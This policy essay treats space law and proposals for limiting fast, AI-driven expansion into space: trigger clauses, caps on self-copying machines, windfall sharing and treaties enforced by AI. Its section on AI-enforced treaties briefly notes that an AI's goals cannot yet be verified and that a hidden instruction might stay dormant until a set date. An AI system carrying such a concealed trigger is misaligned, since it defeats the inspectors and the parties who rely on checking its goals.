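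The autonomous weapons talks are a more discouraging precedent than the COPUOS talks. In November 2026, after 13 years of discussion, governments at a UN conference in Geneva agreed to begin developing rules (The Science Diplomat, *U.N. advances autonomous weapons rules without committing to a treaty*, 2026). Experts have two years to write them, and nobody has decided whether they will be binding. If the experts finish on time, the process will have taken 15 years, long enough for something that doubles every year to grow 32,768-fold.

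These comparisons are somewhat unfair to the diplomats. A delay does this much harm only if the industry is already growing, and no self-copying industry exists. Thirteen years of talks would do no harm if they ended before the first machine landed. States have also moved faster when they wanted to. The UN resolution came eight months after the American pledge, although it is not binding.

The formula can also be used to calculate how long governments have to decide. If they would accept a k-fold increase in an industry while they debate it, they have d × log₂(k) months. For a tenfold increase, that is three years and four months at yearly doubling, which a determined group of states could probably manage. At monthly doubling, it is about 100 days. The only procedure described here that comes close is the 120-day American certificate process, in which officials start with a presumption of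 approval.

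## Critics of the current regime

Faster enforcement would achieve little if the rules were wrong. Critics of space law disagree about what is wrong with it. Some find it too weak, some find it too restrictive, and others object to who benefits from it or how much it leaves to companies. (The political scientist Daniel Deudney makes a separate argument against large-scale expansion itself.) Some of these complaints have little to do with a runaway first mover, and at least one of the proposed remedies would help such an actor.

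### A bargain between superpowers

The United States and the Soviet Union shaped most of the Outer Space Treaty when hardly any other country could launch a satellite. In *The Outer Space Treaty Won't Save Us From Ourselves*, the astronomers Barentine and Venkatesan (2026) call it "a weak legal instrument" that cannot enforce its own terms or settle disputes. In their view, it has worked because its parties chose to follow certain norms. They compare it to the League of Nations, which also relied on goodwill and failed to prevent the Second World War.

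Recent news gives the critics some support. In September 2026 the United States acknowledged for the first time that it has put weapons in space (Associated Press, 2026, *U.S. acknowledges for the first time that it has deployed weapons*). In November the media reported that intelligence services expected Russia to launch a nuclear weapon into orbit within sixty days, which Russia denied (Hall, 2026, *Outer Space Arms Race*). In December Russia told the UN that it would stop reporting its military satellites, in breach of a fifty-year-old agreement (Gohd, 2026, *Russia tells the UN it will no longer report its military satellites*).

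The American weapons are probably lawful, because the only weapons the treaty bans from orbit are weapons of mass destruction. A Russian nuclear weapon in orbit would be plainly illegal, but other states would struggle to prove that it existed because, as Hall points out, their right to visit does not extend to orbit. Russia's refusal to report its satellites breaks a clear duty but carries no penalty.

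Barentine and Venkatesan also argue that because the treaty bars states from interfering with one another, late arrivals must work around whoever already occupies the best sites, such as the Moon's few sunlit ridges.

Some critics would give space legal status as an environment, with a value of its own apart from its use to people, and make environmental impact a condition of every licence. They point to the peaceful management of Antarctica as a model. Their proposal would fill a gap, because today a company that ground up an asteroid would damage nobody's property and contaminate nothing in the usual sense. If the law protected the asteroid itself, its destruction would count as harm, and a regulator would have to consider that harm before launch.

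The regulator would still be part of a government that wants its companies to win. The United States is trying to cut back environmental reviews of launch sites on Earth, and it seems unlikely to add reviews for asteroids. Barentine and Venkatesan blame the trouble mainly on a lack of goodwill, which a new text could not supply, and they concede that the treaty "remains our best option to date".

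Critics who say the Outer Space Treaty ignores companies are only partly right. The Soviet Union wanted to keep private companies out of space, and the United States refused. Article VI settled the dispute by making states responsible for what their companies do there. The drafters therefore expected companies in space, but probably not one that its own government could hardly do without.

### Land that nobody can own

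Advocates of private property think the treaty already restricts too much. In Reason's *Why You Can't Settle Mars or Colonize the Moon Without Real Property Rights* (2026), the historian Rainer Zitelmann describes a hypothetical asteroid-mining startup. Its profits are at least five years away, several similar firms have failed, and other countries may sue for a share of whatever it brings home. He admits such a suit would probably fail, but he thinks investors will stay away until the law is certain.

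Zitelmann's harder case is a Martian town in 2075 with several thousand residents. On a strict reading of the treaty, none of them could own the ground under their homes. They could not lease it either, because no state would own it. He notes that even China and Vietnam sell long-term rights to use land, and he thinks a town without any such rights would end up as poor as North Korea.

He would give land to whoever reaches and develops it. If SpaceX settled Mars, it would get an area about the size of Singapore, roughly 1/200,000 of the planet's surface. The company could put the land into a trust and sell shares to pay for the voyage. A miner could own all of a small asteroid.

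Alan Wasser, a former head of the National Space Society, an American group that promotes space settlement, has a similar plan called land claims recognition. Governments would commit in advance to recognising settlers' ownership, according to the National Space Society's *New International Law Textbook Discusses Lunar Real Estate*. Wasser and his co-author Douglas Jobes argue that a state appropriates land if it grants a title, but not if it accepts one that settlers have claimed for themselves. They also argue that a state's duty to supervise companies does not subject those companies to the state's own restrictions, just as a baseball coach supervises players who may run onto the field when the coach may not.

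The analogy is clever, but most space lawyers think Article II binds companies too. Owning land also means keeping other people off it. In *The Listed Frontier*, the blogger thecuttingfloor replies to Zitelmann that title to Martian land would need courts, insurers and eventually force behind it. If a dozen governments supplied these, their protection of the settlers' land would look a lot like sovereignty.

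The evidence that missing property rights hold back investment is mixed. The New Atlantis, an American magazine, contrasts the undeveloped Antarctic with the resource boom in the Arctic, where ownership is much clearer. But much of the Antarctic lies under kilometres of ice, so the comparison is weaker evidence than it seems. Bluefors, a Finnish maker of refrigeration equipment, has signed a contract worth up to $300 million for helium-3 that an American company, Interlune, hopes to mine on the Moon, even though neither company owns any of the Moon. The argument for property rights is stronger for towns beyond Earth, which nobody has tried to finance on a large scale.

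Zitelmann wants to leave room for competitors, but his rule would let a fast-growing company claim a whole planet, because it limits the size of each claim and not the number of claims one owner can make. If a company could claim another area the size of Singapore each time its machines had developed the last, and its holdings doubled every year, it would own all of Mars in under eighteen years. With monthly doubling, it would take under eighteen months.

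Zitelmann sees the danger of a race when he considers that China might reach Mars first, withdraw from the Outer Space Treaty on a year's notice and claim the whole planet. He wants a new treaty before anyone knows who will win, and in *Space travel's new frontier* he asks President Trump to start the talks. This is a good argument for early agreement, as in Antarctica, whatever one thinks of his property rule.

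Zitelmann doubts that settlers would wait for the law. In *What history can teach us about the future of property rights*, he points to squatters in the American West who farmed and sold land before the government gave them any right to it, though the comparison leaves out the people who already lived on much of that land. Chinese peasants went back to private farming before the state lifted its ban in 1982, and Vietnamese farmers did much the same in a practice known as "fence breaking". *New space property age*, a 2021 paper on space law, treats the same tendency as a threat because commercial practice could harden into custom and erode existing law. Both views imply that the first settlers' habits may matter more than any later treaty.

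Another essay, *Property and sovereignty in space*, recommends property rights that are consistent with the treaty, because a government might leave the treaty and claim its settlers' territory if they have no legal protection. Such rights might keep states from leaving, but they would still have to specify how much one owner may hold.

### The benefit of all countries

The Australian space lawyer Cassandra Steer, in CIGI's *Space Citizen* (2025), finds that countries have not had the equal access and shared benefit that Article I promises. More than seventy countries have space programmes, but SpaceX owns more than half of all working satellites. A few rich economies have gained most of the wealth and the best orbits, and small Pacific island states cannot afford many satellite services.

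Steer thinks this was part of the original bargain. Smaller countries wanted a guarantee that powerful ones would not monopolise space. The powerful countries agreed to the wording because they believed it did not restrict them.

Countries that cannot launch anything have responded in different ways. During the debates over the deep seabed, a Sri Lankan delegate told those hoping to mine metal nodules from the ocean floor: "If you take them away, you take away my property." This approach gives a poor country a claim to a share, if the miners accept it. Mauritius instead became the seventieth signatory of the Artemis Accords in July 2026, and its representative hoped that space would serve humanity "by protecting our oceans and coastlines". Joining gives Mauritius a voice in a group whose rules the United States has largely written.

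Yap and colleagues explain why sharing between countries is hard to organise. Villages often manage a common pasture or fishery well when everyone knows its boundaries, the users help write the rules, and somebody watches for cheats and punishes them. Few of these conditions exist between countries. There is no authority that most nations accept, and people who live far apart have less reason to trust one another.

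At a 2022 conference, they and other participants worked out four possible futures for the next 50 to 100 years. The futures differ in how equally people share space resources and how closely space management fits with environmental policy on Earth.

- **Space Cartel:** rich companies and a few powerful states take resources first come, first served, and write their own rules.
- **Earth-centric Gold Rush:** advanced countries and large firms grab resources in the name of solving problems on Earth.
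- **Open Space:** settlers share fairly in space, while the Earth's environment pays for it.
- **Earth-Space Sustainability:** countries share the benefits and manage both environments together.

These scenarios are not forecasts, so they cannot show which future is likely. But Yap and colleagues built the two unequal futures by extending present trends, and needed deliberate political change to reach the other two. In the Space Cartel scenario, India and other rising powers work their way into the system instead of overturning it, and the countries still outside fall further behind.

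The usual reply is that someone has to pay for space exploration. The Space Review's *Two futures on the Moon* argues that governments should answer to the taxpayers who fund their missions, and that "for all mankind" makes nobody responsible for anything. It adds that many benefits, such as satellite navigation and warnings of solar storms, spread beyond those taxpayers anyway.

That is a good reply for services that people can share without using them up. A navigation signal reaches Mauritius whether or not Mauritius paid for the satellite. But if someone has already turned an asteroid into solar panels, nothing is left of it for a country that arrives forty years later, however cheap its rockets are by then. The equity complaint is therefore strongest where the first mover's act is irreversible.

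### Launch companies and chartered companies

SpaceX's share of the mass launched into orbit worldwide rose from less than 10% in 2014 to close to 80% in 2025. *Outsourcing the final frontier* (Marcuzzi and Terzi, 2026), a paper for the University of Cambridge's Bennett School of Public Policy, attributes this rise to SpaceX becoming its own customer. Reusing a rocket pays only if it flies often, and there were too few other customers to keep one busy. SpaceX filled the gap with its own Starlink satellites, which took up 72% of its launches in 2025. Frequent launches lower costs, which makes more satellites affordable, and the profits pay for better rockets. By one estimate, SpaceX is about ten years ahead of its competitors.

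Marcuzzi and Terzi compare it with the East India Companies, which European states chartered to trade in Asia. The English company got its charter in 1600 and came to make treaties, govern territory, run courts and wage war. Governments were slow to restrain it, partly because its collapse would have ruined public finances and partly because the Dutch and French would have gained. In 1693 investigators found that it had been bribing members of Parliament, nearly a quarter of whom owned its shares. In 1773 Parliament put a government-appointed governor-general in charge of its Indian possessions, but the British state did not take over direct rule until 1858.

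Marcuzzi and Terzi see the same forces now. The United States has little reason to weaken SpaceX while it is racing China, whose state company launched 93% of the mass in its domestic market in 2025. Companies that run lunar bases may soon have to decide how large a safety zone is and who may enter it, decisions that governments normally make.

Marcuzzi and Terzi accept that no one lives on the Moon or Mars for a company to conquer or tax, but they think companies can accumulate power in the same way without subjects. Their own figures also give some reason to doubt that this power would be permanent, since the Portuguese, Dutch and English each dominated the Asian trade in turn. Marcuzzi and Terzi answer that norms could become entrenched while one company leads, and that many of the arrangements the East India Companies made lasted longer than the companies did.

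A government also has power over space companies, because it can withhold licences and contracts. In 2025 President Trump threatened to cancel SpaceX's government contracts, and Elon Musk threatened to retire the capsule that takes American astronauts to the International Space Station. Musk withdrew his threat within hours. The quarrel showed that each side could badly hurt the other, so neither had full control.

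SpaceX has also owned the AI developer xAI since February 2026. One company now handles AI research, satellite manufacturing and launch, several of the stages through which an early lead could grow. A rival AI developer that wanted to build in space might have to buy launches from a competitor. SpaceX is still a long way from a self-copying industry, and its AI models are not the strongest, but no treaty or competition rule for space addresses this combination of businesses.

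Marcuzzi and Terzi think that governments will refuse any remedy that slows their own champion. They propose these instead:

- attach conditions on competition and data access to government contracts
- keep a second launch supplier in business, even at extra cost
- put a government-appointed representative on the company's board
- buy a minority stake, as Washington has done with the chipmaker Intel
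- coordinate purchases among Artemis partners to support an alternative

These measures would make the United States less dependent on SpaceX but would do much less for anyone else. A director appointed by Washington would give Americans more say over the company but would give Brazilians none, and the lead over the rest of the world would remain.

### The case for keeping the treaty

No state has claimed a celestial body in the nearly sixty years since the treaty opened for signature. Even governments that want the resources have worked around the ban rather than defied it, as the American mining law and the Artemis Accords show. In August 2025 Sean Duffy, then NASA's acting administrator, said of the Moon's south pole, "We want to get there first and claim that for America." Lawyers objected at once, and the United States has made no formal claim.

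This record is encouraging, but it is a weak test of the treaty because for most of those years nobody could have occupied a celestial body. Marcuzzi and Terzi make the same point about Antarctica, and they expect the space treaty to come under commercial pressure that the Antarctic treaty has not faced.

Defenders also see the treaty's vagueness as a strength. The Space Review's *Why the vagueness of the Outer Space Treaty* argues that open-ended terms let rival powers join without giving up options they might later want. Steer compares the treaty to a national constitution, which sets out principles, is hard to change, and leaves details to ordinary laws. Scientists came to set limits on contamination in roughly this way, without anyone amending the treaty.

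Whoever acts first can also interpret vague terms in their own favour. The same flexibility allowed the United States and its partners to interpret the Outer Space Treaty as permitting mining, though it never mentions mining. Unlike most constitutions, the treaty has no court to decide when an interpretation has gone too far.

Steer's best argument against replacing the treaty is that renegotiation would need broad agreement on every word at a time when states agree on very little. She expects it to produce a weaker text and unravel what already works. Legally, an amendment would bind only the states that accepted it, so the old rules would still apply to everyone else. The greater risk is political, because leaving the treaty would be easier to justify once governments had declared it obsolete.

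The people most eager to reopen the Outer Space Treaty also tend to want fewer limits on first movers. Zitelmann wants private ownership of land in space. Blaze Media's *Trump's space order shows why the Outer Space Treaty must go* calls for abandoning the treaty and predicts that the nations able to pursue and defend their interests in space will control it. This helps explain why *Star Wars*, from the British think tank Common Wealth, urges the left to defend a treaty it might otherwise criticise as toothless.

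### Remedies that conflict

The critics' proposals are not all compatible. The table shows what each would require and how it would affect someone who expanded very quickly.

| Proposal | Main obstacle | Effect on a fast first mover |
|---|---|---|
| Protect space as an environment and review impacts before licensing | Competing governments would have to apply it to their own companies | Could stop it before launch |
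| Give land to whoever develops it | Most lawyers think Article II forbids it | Rewards it and secures its gains |
| Share benefits and decisions more widely | The countries that would have to share can refuse | Makes winning less valuable without slowing the winner |
| Reduce governments' dependence on one company | Governments must pay for weaker suppliers | Gives its home government more control over it |

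Some combinations would be worse than either proposal alone. If the US government bought a stake in SpaceX, and SpaceX then acquired title to part of Mars, the United States would own a share of Martian land. That would be hard to distinguish from the national appropriation that Article II forbids. Keeping more launch companies in business would make a monopoly less likely, but it would also add competitors to the race.

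The critics disagree most clearly about Antarctica. Barentine and Venkatesan admire it as shared stewardship. The New Atlantis treats it as a warning about what happens without property rights, and Marcuzzi and Terzi see a treaty that has never faced commercial pressure. They mostly agree on the facts. Whether an untouched continent counts as a success depends on whether one worries more about leaving resources unused or about developing them too quickly. Someone concerned about irreversible acts should usually worry more about developing too quickly.

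Advocates of space settlement often agree with those worried about lock-in that the stakes are high. Mark Hopkins, writing as head of the National Space Society in *The Long Run Geopolitics of Space Settlements*, estimates that the solar system has enough material for settlements with a million times the Earth's land area. Adding the Americas to the known world changed history, though it increased the available land by a factor of only about one and a half. He concludes that whoever leads the settlement of space will profoundly shape civilisation, which he takes as a reason to hurry.

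The critics' complaint about corporate power is the most urgent for preventing lock-in, because power is already becoming concentrated and each launch concentrates it further. Their complaint about equity matters most for resources that a first mover can use up. Weapons in orbit and missing registrations are serious, but they would be problems even if nobody settled another world.

Reform may also come too late. According to The Space Review's essay on vagueness, states are extremely unlikely to change the treaty before a disaster, such as a debris cascade or a skirmish on the Moon. Marcuzzi and Terzi found that governments likewise restrained chartered companies only after the costs had become hard to ignore. Britain could still take India from the East India Company in 1858 because the company depended on British ships, soldiers and credit. A company whose machines could build everything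 they needed would depend on its government for much less.

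## Proposals for limiting AI-driven expansion

Only a few researchers have proposed limits with fast, AI-driven expansion in mind, and most of their proposals are a paragraph or two long. The main list is in MacAskill and Moorhouse's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, and MacAskill adds detail in Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better*. Neither drafts a rule or covers in much detail who would settle disputes or check compliance. Where the proposals leave these points open, the table uses the most natural reading.

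| Proposal | What starts it | Who decides | How others could check | Closest existing rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ban on owning or using off-world resources | Entry into force | The parties together | Launch records, telescopes | Antarctic mining ban |
| UN approval for each claim or use | An application | A UN body | Any unapproved mine is a breach | Seabed contracts |
| Norm against grabbing resources | Nothing formal | Each government for itself | Self-reporting | Pledges on anti-satellite tests |
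| Rule tied to an intelligence explosion | AI does half of AI research | Unclear | Data from AI companies | Seabed two-year clause |
| Rule tied to the size of the space economy | Space reaches 1% of Earth's economy | Statisticians | National accounts | Moon Agreement's promise of a regime |
| Consensus on leaving the Solar System | Each mission | Nearly all states | Inspection before launch | COSPAR's rules for icy worlds |
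| Allocation agreed in advance | The first large claims | States, by treaty | Registers of ownership | Reserved orbital positions |
| Limits on self-copying machines | Each launch | The licensing state | Inspection before launch | Planetary protection |
| Treaty enforced by AI | Always on | The agreed text | Each side examines the other's AI | Antarctic inspections |

### Bans, permits and norms

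The strictest option is a ban on owning or using resources from beyond Earth. A milder one would require UN approval first, and the mildest is a widely shared norm. Governments could apply any of these to objects in orbit, to the rest of the Solar System, or only to what lies outside it.

A ban may be worth having even if nobody can enforce it directly. MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that if seizing resources clearly breaks international law, other countries are more likely to step in while they still can. Today, rivals of an asteroid company would first have to establish that its actions count as "appropriation."

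The effect of requiring UN approval depends on what happens when the UN cannot agree. If mining were barred until the UN approved it, and the UN decided by consensus as COPUOS does, any one of COPUOS's 110 members could block every mine, and the United States would surely stay out. If mining could go ahead without a decision, the rule would have the same weakness as the seabed clause. Majority voting would avoid both problems, but the main space powers have shown little interest in letting others outvote them.

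Forethought also suggests that, this century, no single country or company should be allowed to harness most of the Sun's output or claim most of the star systems and galaxies within reach. Hardly any government would feel it was giving anything up now by agreeing to this. But the limit would have to be far lower to protect latecomers, because an owner with 1% of the Sun's output would be well within it and still have about 190 billion times as much power as humanity uses today.

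Norms for small-scale mining are easier to influence because states are negotiating them now. Forethought recommends norms that would still make sense if mining grew enormously. A rule that miners keep what they dig up fails that test, because it does no harm when someone extracts ten tonnes of ice but would decide who owns the asteroid belt. A rule that nobody may use up a whole celestial body does better, and similar wording is among the disputed proposals before the UN working group.

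### Rules that wait for a signal

Any of these restrictions could be written to take effect only when a stated condition is met. This makes them easier to accept, because a government that expects no intelligence explosion gives up nothing by promising to act if one happens. For space, MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest two such conditions: the start of an intelligence explosion, or a space economy worth 1% of Earth's.

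They suggest marking the start of an intelligence explosion as the point at which AI has automated half the labour of machine-learning researchers. They offer this threshold as a general alarm because, if every advance is modest, people may never agree that something serious is happening. It would also be useful as a legal trigger because it would probably come well before any factory in space.

However, it is hard to define when AI is doing half of the labour. If AI writes nearly all the code while people choose the experiments, its share could be 90% by hours saved but 30% by importance. METR's wide range of estimates for the speed-up at Anthropic suggests that even honest measurements could differ greatly. The companies with the best data would also be the ones the rule restrained.

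The 1% condition looks more objective, but it is a poor measure of expansion beyond Earth. World output is roughly $115 trillion a year, so the threshold would be about $1.15 trillion. 80,000 Hours puts the private space industry at just over $300 billion and government space budgets at about $70 billion, together about a third of the threshold. Nearly all of this comes from rockets, satellites and services for people on Earth. Morgan Stanley, an investment bank, expects the private industry to pass $1 trillion by 2040, so satellite services could bring the total most of the way to the threshold without any mining beyond Earth.

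Meanwhile, the industry the rule is meant to limit might barely show up in economic statistics. A factory that puts all its output into building more factories sells nothing, so statisticians would have to estimate a price for machines that nobody buys. Even if they got the price right, an industry that doubled every month would grow from 1% of the size of Earth's economy to the same size in under seven months.

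### Leaving the Solar System

MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that international agreements could also permit missions beyond the Solar System only with a high degree of consensus among countries, though they don't specify how much. The delay would give people time to work out, with help from superintelligent AI, how to govern settlement before it starts. Forethought credits Toby Ord with a related idea, that any new space law or treaty could include a short clause making travel beyond the Solar System conditional on international agreement, or allowing only missions that others have verified as scientific. An exception for scientific missions would fit existing practice, since the five spacecraft now on their way out of the Solar System are all scientific probes.

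A state likely to expand first can block new limits in COPUOS, which decides by consensus. If launches also needed consensus approval, consensus would favour restraint, because any other state could block that state's launch.

MacAskill and Moorhouse think such a clause might pass without much objection because hardly anyone in space law is paying attention to the subject. That is plausible, but the clause would be hard to enforce. Even a thousandth of a Dyson swarm could supply enough energy in about a day to launch billions of small probes at close to the speed of light, and a state that owned that much would have little reason to fear objections. The clause would work best as a backup to a rule that prevented any one state from getting that far ahead.

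80,000 Hours suggests a different safeguard, which it calls speculative: uncrewed missions would have to stay able to respond to messages from Earth, so that humanity could change their course if it came to agree that they were doing harm. But a message sent a year after the launch of a probe travelling at 99% of the speed of light would not catch up until the probe was 99 light years away, so a probe bound for any nearer star would already have arrived. The settlement that the probe built would therefore also have to obey messages from Earth, and anyone who stole the command codes could control every settlement at once.

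### Dividing things up in advance

Rules for property and disputes could also be set before any disputes arise. 80,000 Hours argues that without them, states and companies will race to grab what they can and take more risks. But if everyone had to share everything, nobody would have much reason to go. It suggests clear rules for windfalls, an idea that others have proposed for profits from AI. A company could keep ordinary profits and would owe the rest of the world a share only of gains above some enormous threshold.

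A windfall rule would not affect miners in the next few decades, so it should be easier to pass than the Moon Agreement's promise to share benefits. However, if the company paid in money and kept the collectors, other countries would be richer but just as dependent on it. A share of the collectors or the power they produce would give those countries something they could build on. A court would also have to be able to enforce payment when it came due, so the rule would need collateral on Earth or a stake that other countries held from the start.

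### Limits on machines that copy themselves

Some advocates of stricter space governance would concentrate on three technologies that lead to a Dyson swarm: self-copying machines, asteroid mining and solar power in space. They argue that the swarm will inherit whatever rules and habits these industries develop first. Each step already has a lawful precedent. Japan's Hayabusa2 and NASA's OSIRIS-REx brought back pieces of asteroids, which the agencies kept with little protest, and NASA's Parker Solar Probe runs on sunlight while orbiting the Sun.

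Self-copying machines matter most of the three. An asteroid mine that buys its equipment from Earth grows about as fast as its suppliers, while one that builds its own can keep doubling. A ban on machines that can copy themselves completely would be simple to state, but a designer could evade it with a machine that makes every part of its copy except one screw.

A better rule might require every machine to depend on a part that only factories on Earth make, such as its main computer chip. If a thousandth of each machine's mass had to come from Earth, a million tonnes of new machinery would need a thousand tonnes of parts, or about sixty Falcon 9 launches. Other states could see those launches, and the licensing government could stop them. The rule would fail if the machines became able to make the part themselves, so somebody would have to prevent that.

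The owner of solar collectors can shade everyone else's by putting its own closer to the Sun. At half the distance, a collector needs only a quarter of the area to block the same light. Rivals would have reason to keep moving inwards until their equipment overheated. States could extend the ITU's rule against harmful radio interference to cover blocking sunlight, and this would be much easier to agree on before anyone had collectors to protect.

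### A trigger clause, drafted

None of the proposals includes a trigger clause that a government could sign. The illustrative draft below follows the Antarctic model, in which the restriction stays in place until the parties agree on something better.

| Part | Draft |
|---|---|
| Measured quantity | The power available to machines that mine, refine or manufacture beyond Earth, added up for each party and every company it is responsible for |
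| Threshold | 10 megawatts for any one party |
| Measuring body | A technical panel that inspects cargo before launch, receives operators' data and decides by a two-thirds vote |
| If the panel cannot decide | Sixty days after a complaint, the threshold counts as reached |
| Default restriction | No party may go above 10 megawatts until the parties have agreed how to divide up resources; those below may catch up |
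| Review | Every five years, when the parties may change the threshold by a two-thirds vote |
| Expiry | Twenty years after entry into force, unless a majority of parties renews it |

Ten megawatts is a hundred times the output of the reactor that NASA wants to put on the Moon, so the clause would not restrict the bases now being planned. Reaching the power that humanity uses today would take about 21 doublings from there. Even if a violator doubled its power every month, the parties would have about 21 months before it reached that level.

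Forethought recommends that major new laws expire after about twenty years unless legislators review and renew them. Thomas Jefferson wanted every law to expire after 19 years because he believed the earth belongs to the living. Intelsat, which built the first global network of communications satellites, began in 1964 under interim agreements, which helped persuade countries other than the United States to join. Talks on permanent agreements started five years later, and those agreements came into force four years after that.

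Forethought warns that an expiry date might lead states to spend huge resources competing for influence as renewal approached. Under the draft, a leader could not end the cap simply by refusing to renew it, because a majority is enough to renew it. Forethought also suggests measuring the term in "subjective" time, so that a law ends after computers have done a certain amount of work. This would suit a world in which AI does a century's worth of thinking in a few years. But an owner who wanted the cap to lapse could make it expire sooner by running pointless calculations.

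A company might evade the limit by registering subsidiaries in many countries and keeping each just under it. If all 118 parties to the Outer Space Treaty signed the agreement and each registered a subsidiary, the company could reach 1,180 megawatts, almost seven doublings of the limit. The parties could close this gap by also adding up everything one owner controls. They would need to count collectors in storage as well, or a company could stay at 9.9 megawatts for years while it stockpiled folded panels. Power from satellites is harder to handle. SpaceX's planned data centres would produce about 100 gigawatts, none of which would count until some of it went to a mine.

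The accused state might dispute the measurement by claiming that its collectors power an observatory, and the panel might split along national lines. Under the draft, the restriction applies if the panel deadlocks. In sixty days, an industry that doubles monthly would grow fourfold, from 10 to 40 megawatts, which is tolerable. Rivals could abuse the rule by complaining about everyone, but a false alarm would do an honest miner little harm because a company running a two-megawatt mine could still expand it fivefold.

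*Secret activity.* Generating ten megawatts would take about 22,000 square metres of collectors, roughly three football pitches. They would look about as bright as an asteroid 170 metres across, and astronomers have found only about half of the near-Earth asteroids of that size. Telescopes alone would therefore miss a violation at the threshold. The clause depends on inspection before launch, when there are few machines and they are still on the ground. A state could get around it by hiding self-copying equipment inside an ordinary satellite.

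The draft is weakest against a state that does not sign. Suppose an outsider passes 10 megawatts and doubles every month, and the parties take three months to notice and lift their own cap. In the simple model of two equal owners, the outsider ends up with 89% of the material. The clause should therefore enter into force only once the United States, China and Russia have all ratified it, much as the Outer Space Treaty required ratification by three named powers. That gives each of them a veto, but a cap that left one of them out could be worse than no cap.

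The main powers could also start limiting expansion without a treaty. Forethought imagines the United States pledging to cap the power generation it adds each year and keeping that pledge, after which China does the same. Since each could see the other's power stations and respond, neither would gain much by cheating. Similar pledges could cap growth in space, as long as that growth was slow enough for each side to respond to the other.

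### Agreeing before anyone knows who will lead

The best reason to negotiate now is that the United States and China do not yet know which of them will come out ahead. MacAskill and Moorhouse call this a "veil of ignorance," the philosopher John Rawls's term for choosing the rules of a society without knowing one's own place in it. Most people would prefer a guaranteed 20% of everything to a 20% chance of having it all, so each country might promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it wins.

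An agreement to split space resources equally works because there are so many resources to share. Suppose a government thinks that four times the resources would be twice as good. A guaranteed half is then worth about 71% as much to it as the whole, so it should accept an equal split unless it thinks its chance of winning is above 71%. If it valued each additional star equally, it would reject the split once its chance passed 50%. In both cases, the deal becomes less attractive to the leader as it becomes clearer who will win.

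The calculation assumes that governments want resources for their own sake. A government that cares mostly about being ahead of its rival would value an equal split much less, however large the total. Cold War arms races suggest this motive can be strong. It is also unclear how unsure governments still are about who will win, since American officials may already believe they are winning.

An early deal would have to hold later, when the winner had no reason to honour it. MacAskill and Moorhouse acknowledge that credible commitments are very hard to make, but think AI might help make them.

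### Treaties that AI enforces

Two countries could agree a text and then build their armed forces and police so that no one could order them to break it. Forethought's essay on path dependence describes a method for locking in a constitution and suggests that treaties could use much the same one:

1. The parties train an AI system to understand the treaty and to have its enforcement as a goal.
2. Each country builds its military and police AI to obey the treaty, and to consult the treaty system in unclear cases.
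3. Each country examines the other's AI systems to confirm that they really have these goals.
4. As in Finnveden and colleagues' account of lock-in, the parties keep copies of the original system and use them to check for drift.

Alternatively, a neutral third party could run the enforcing system, which MacAskill and Moorhouse call a "treaty bot". Both countries might want such a treaty because it would spare them a war or economic conflict that neither could otherwise rule out.

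Limits on expansion into space could start with the AI that runs the mines rather than with the armed forces. Both sides could check before launch that the control software would stop replication at the agreed limit, and each new machine would inherit the same software. This would help regulators, who lack the staff to visit millions of machines, and the cap would no longer depend on the company's good behaviour after landing.

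The third step is the obstacle, because researchers cannot yet read a large neural network well enough to be sure of its goals, and a hidden instruction might stay dormant until a particular date. A country would also have to let its main rival study its military AI in detail, which could reveal how to defeat it. Inspectors would then need proof that the systems they examined were the ones in use. The last two problems would be smaller for mining software, which is less sensitive.

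Another difficulty is that the tools for checking compliance may come from the same burst of AI progress that starts the race, so the parties would probably need an ordinary treaty until those tools are ready. A perfectly enforced treaty could also remain in force after everyone wants to end it, which is one reason to give it an expiry date from the start.

### The 2027 conference

The obvious place to raise these proposals is UNISPACE IV, the UN space conference that many states want to hold in Vienna in 2027. The earlier conferences took place in 1968, 1982 and 1999. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Non Paper by the Office for Outer Space Affairs* explains the choice of 2027 by noting that COPUOS's work on long-term sustainability, space resources, and activities on the Moon comes together that year.

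States have not yet agreed to hold UNISPACE IV. UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV Draft Report Language* (2025) still treated the conference as a possibility in June 2025, with its funding unsettled. A year later, many members supported the 2027 date but there was no consensus, according to Martinez. Austria offered a large contribution as host, but other states would still have to cover a shortfall. One delegation insisted that the conference "must take place", according to the automatic transcript of the United Nations' *Committee on the Peaceful Uses of Outer Space, 69th session*. Italy, which chairs the committee, is leading further talks.

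UNOOSA's *UNISPACE IV negotiating document* proposes a high-level segment on the first two days of COPUOS's annual session, followed by six days of regular business. MacAskill and Moorhouse wrote in 2025 that major new agreements on space were likely by about 2027. A two-day segment and non-binding principles on mining would fall well short of such agreements.

Still, a political declaration could take up a few of these ideas. The principles on space resources could include a promise to review them once mining reaches a stated scale, and a line on missions beyond the Solar System might be accepted because nobody is planning such a mission. A cap on self-copying machines would be much harder to agree on. Forethought says the relevant parties do not seriously discuss proposals for governing expansion, and presumes they consider very rapid expansion extremely unlikely within 10 to 30 years.

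Governments could act before reaching an international agreement. Forethought notes that decisions by the leading countries, especially the United States, could set precedents. For instance, the US Commerce Department could require companies to limit self-copying by their machines to receive its new certificate for novel missions, but companies could ignore this condition while the certificate is voluntary.

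The United States and China also agreed in September 2026 to start a dialogue on AI, with a channel for reporting AI incidents, as Axios reported that month. Nothing public so far suggests that the dialogue covers space. A trigger tied to an intelligence explosion would be a reason to add space, because the evidence that one had begun would come from AI companies in those two countries.

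## Whether limits would prevent lock-in or cause it

A treaty strong enough to stop everyone from expanding into space might also be impossible to end. People who fear lock-in therefore disagree about limits. Some want humanity to wait before doing anything irreversible in space. Others think a government able to enforce the wait would be more dangerous than a race to expand.

### The long reflection

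In *The Precipice*, Toby Ord proposes that humanity should first make its own destruction very unlikely and then take its time deciding what kind of future it wants, a period he calls the long reflection. Settling other stars is the usual example of a step that should wait until the reflection is over. MacAskill had described the idea earlier, in interviews that MichaelA (2020) collects in *Quotes about the long reflection*. He imagined ten billion people debating what is valuable for 10,000 years, which for a civilisation that might last billions of years is like a few minutes' thought before choosing a career. The encyclopaedia entry *Long reflection* gives other suggested lengths, from centuries to a million years.

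The main argument for waiting is that every past society made serious moral errors without noticing, so ours probably does too. Aristotle thought hard about ethics and still defended slavery. *For A Deep Reflection* (2026) argues that people who had settled the galaxy a few hundred years ago might have taken slavery with them, and that people who set out today might take factory farming.

Ord's version would let ordinary life and most kinds of progress continue, and people would need only enough confidence in their broad aims before each irreversible step. In a Future of Life Institute interview about *The Precipice*, he said that nobody has to work out the best possible world now, only avoid the ones that are clearly among the worst. The wait could also be short. *For A Deep Reflection* suggests that AI might do more of this thinking in a few years than people could do in a thousand.

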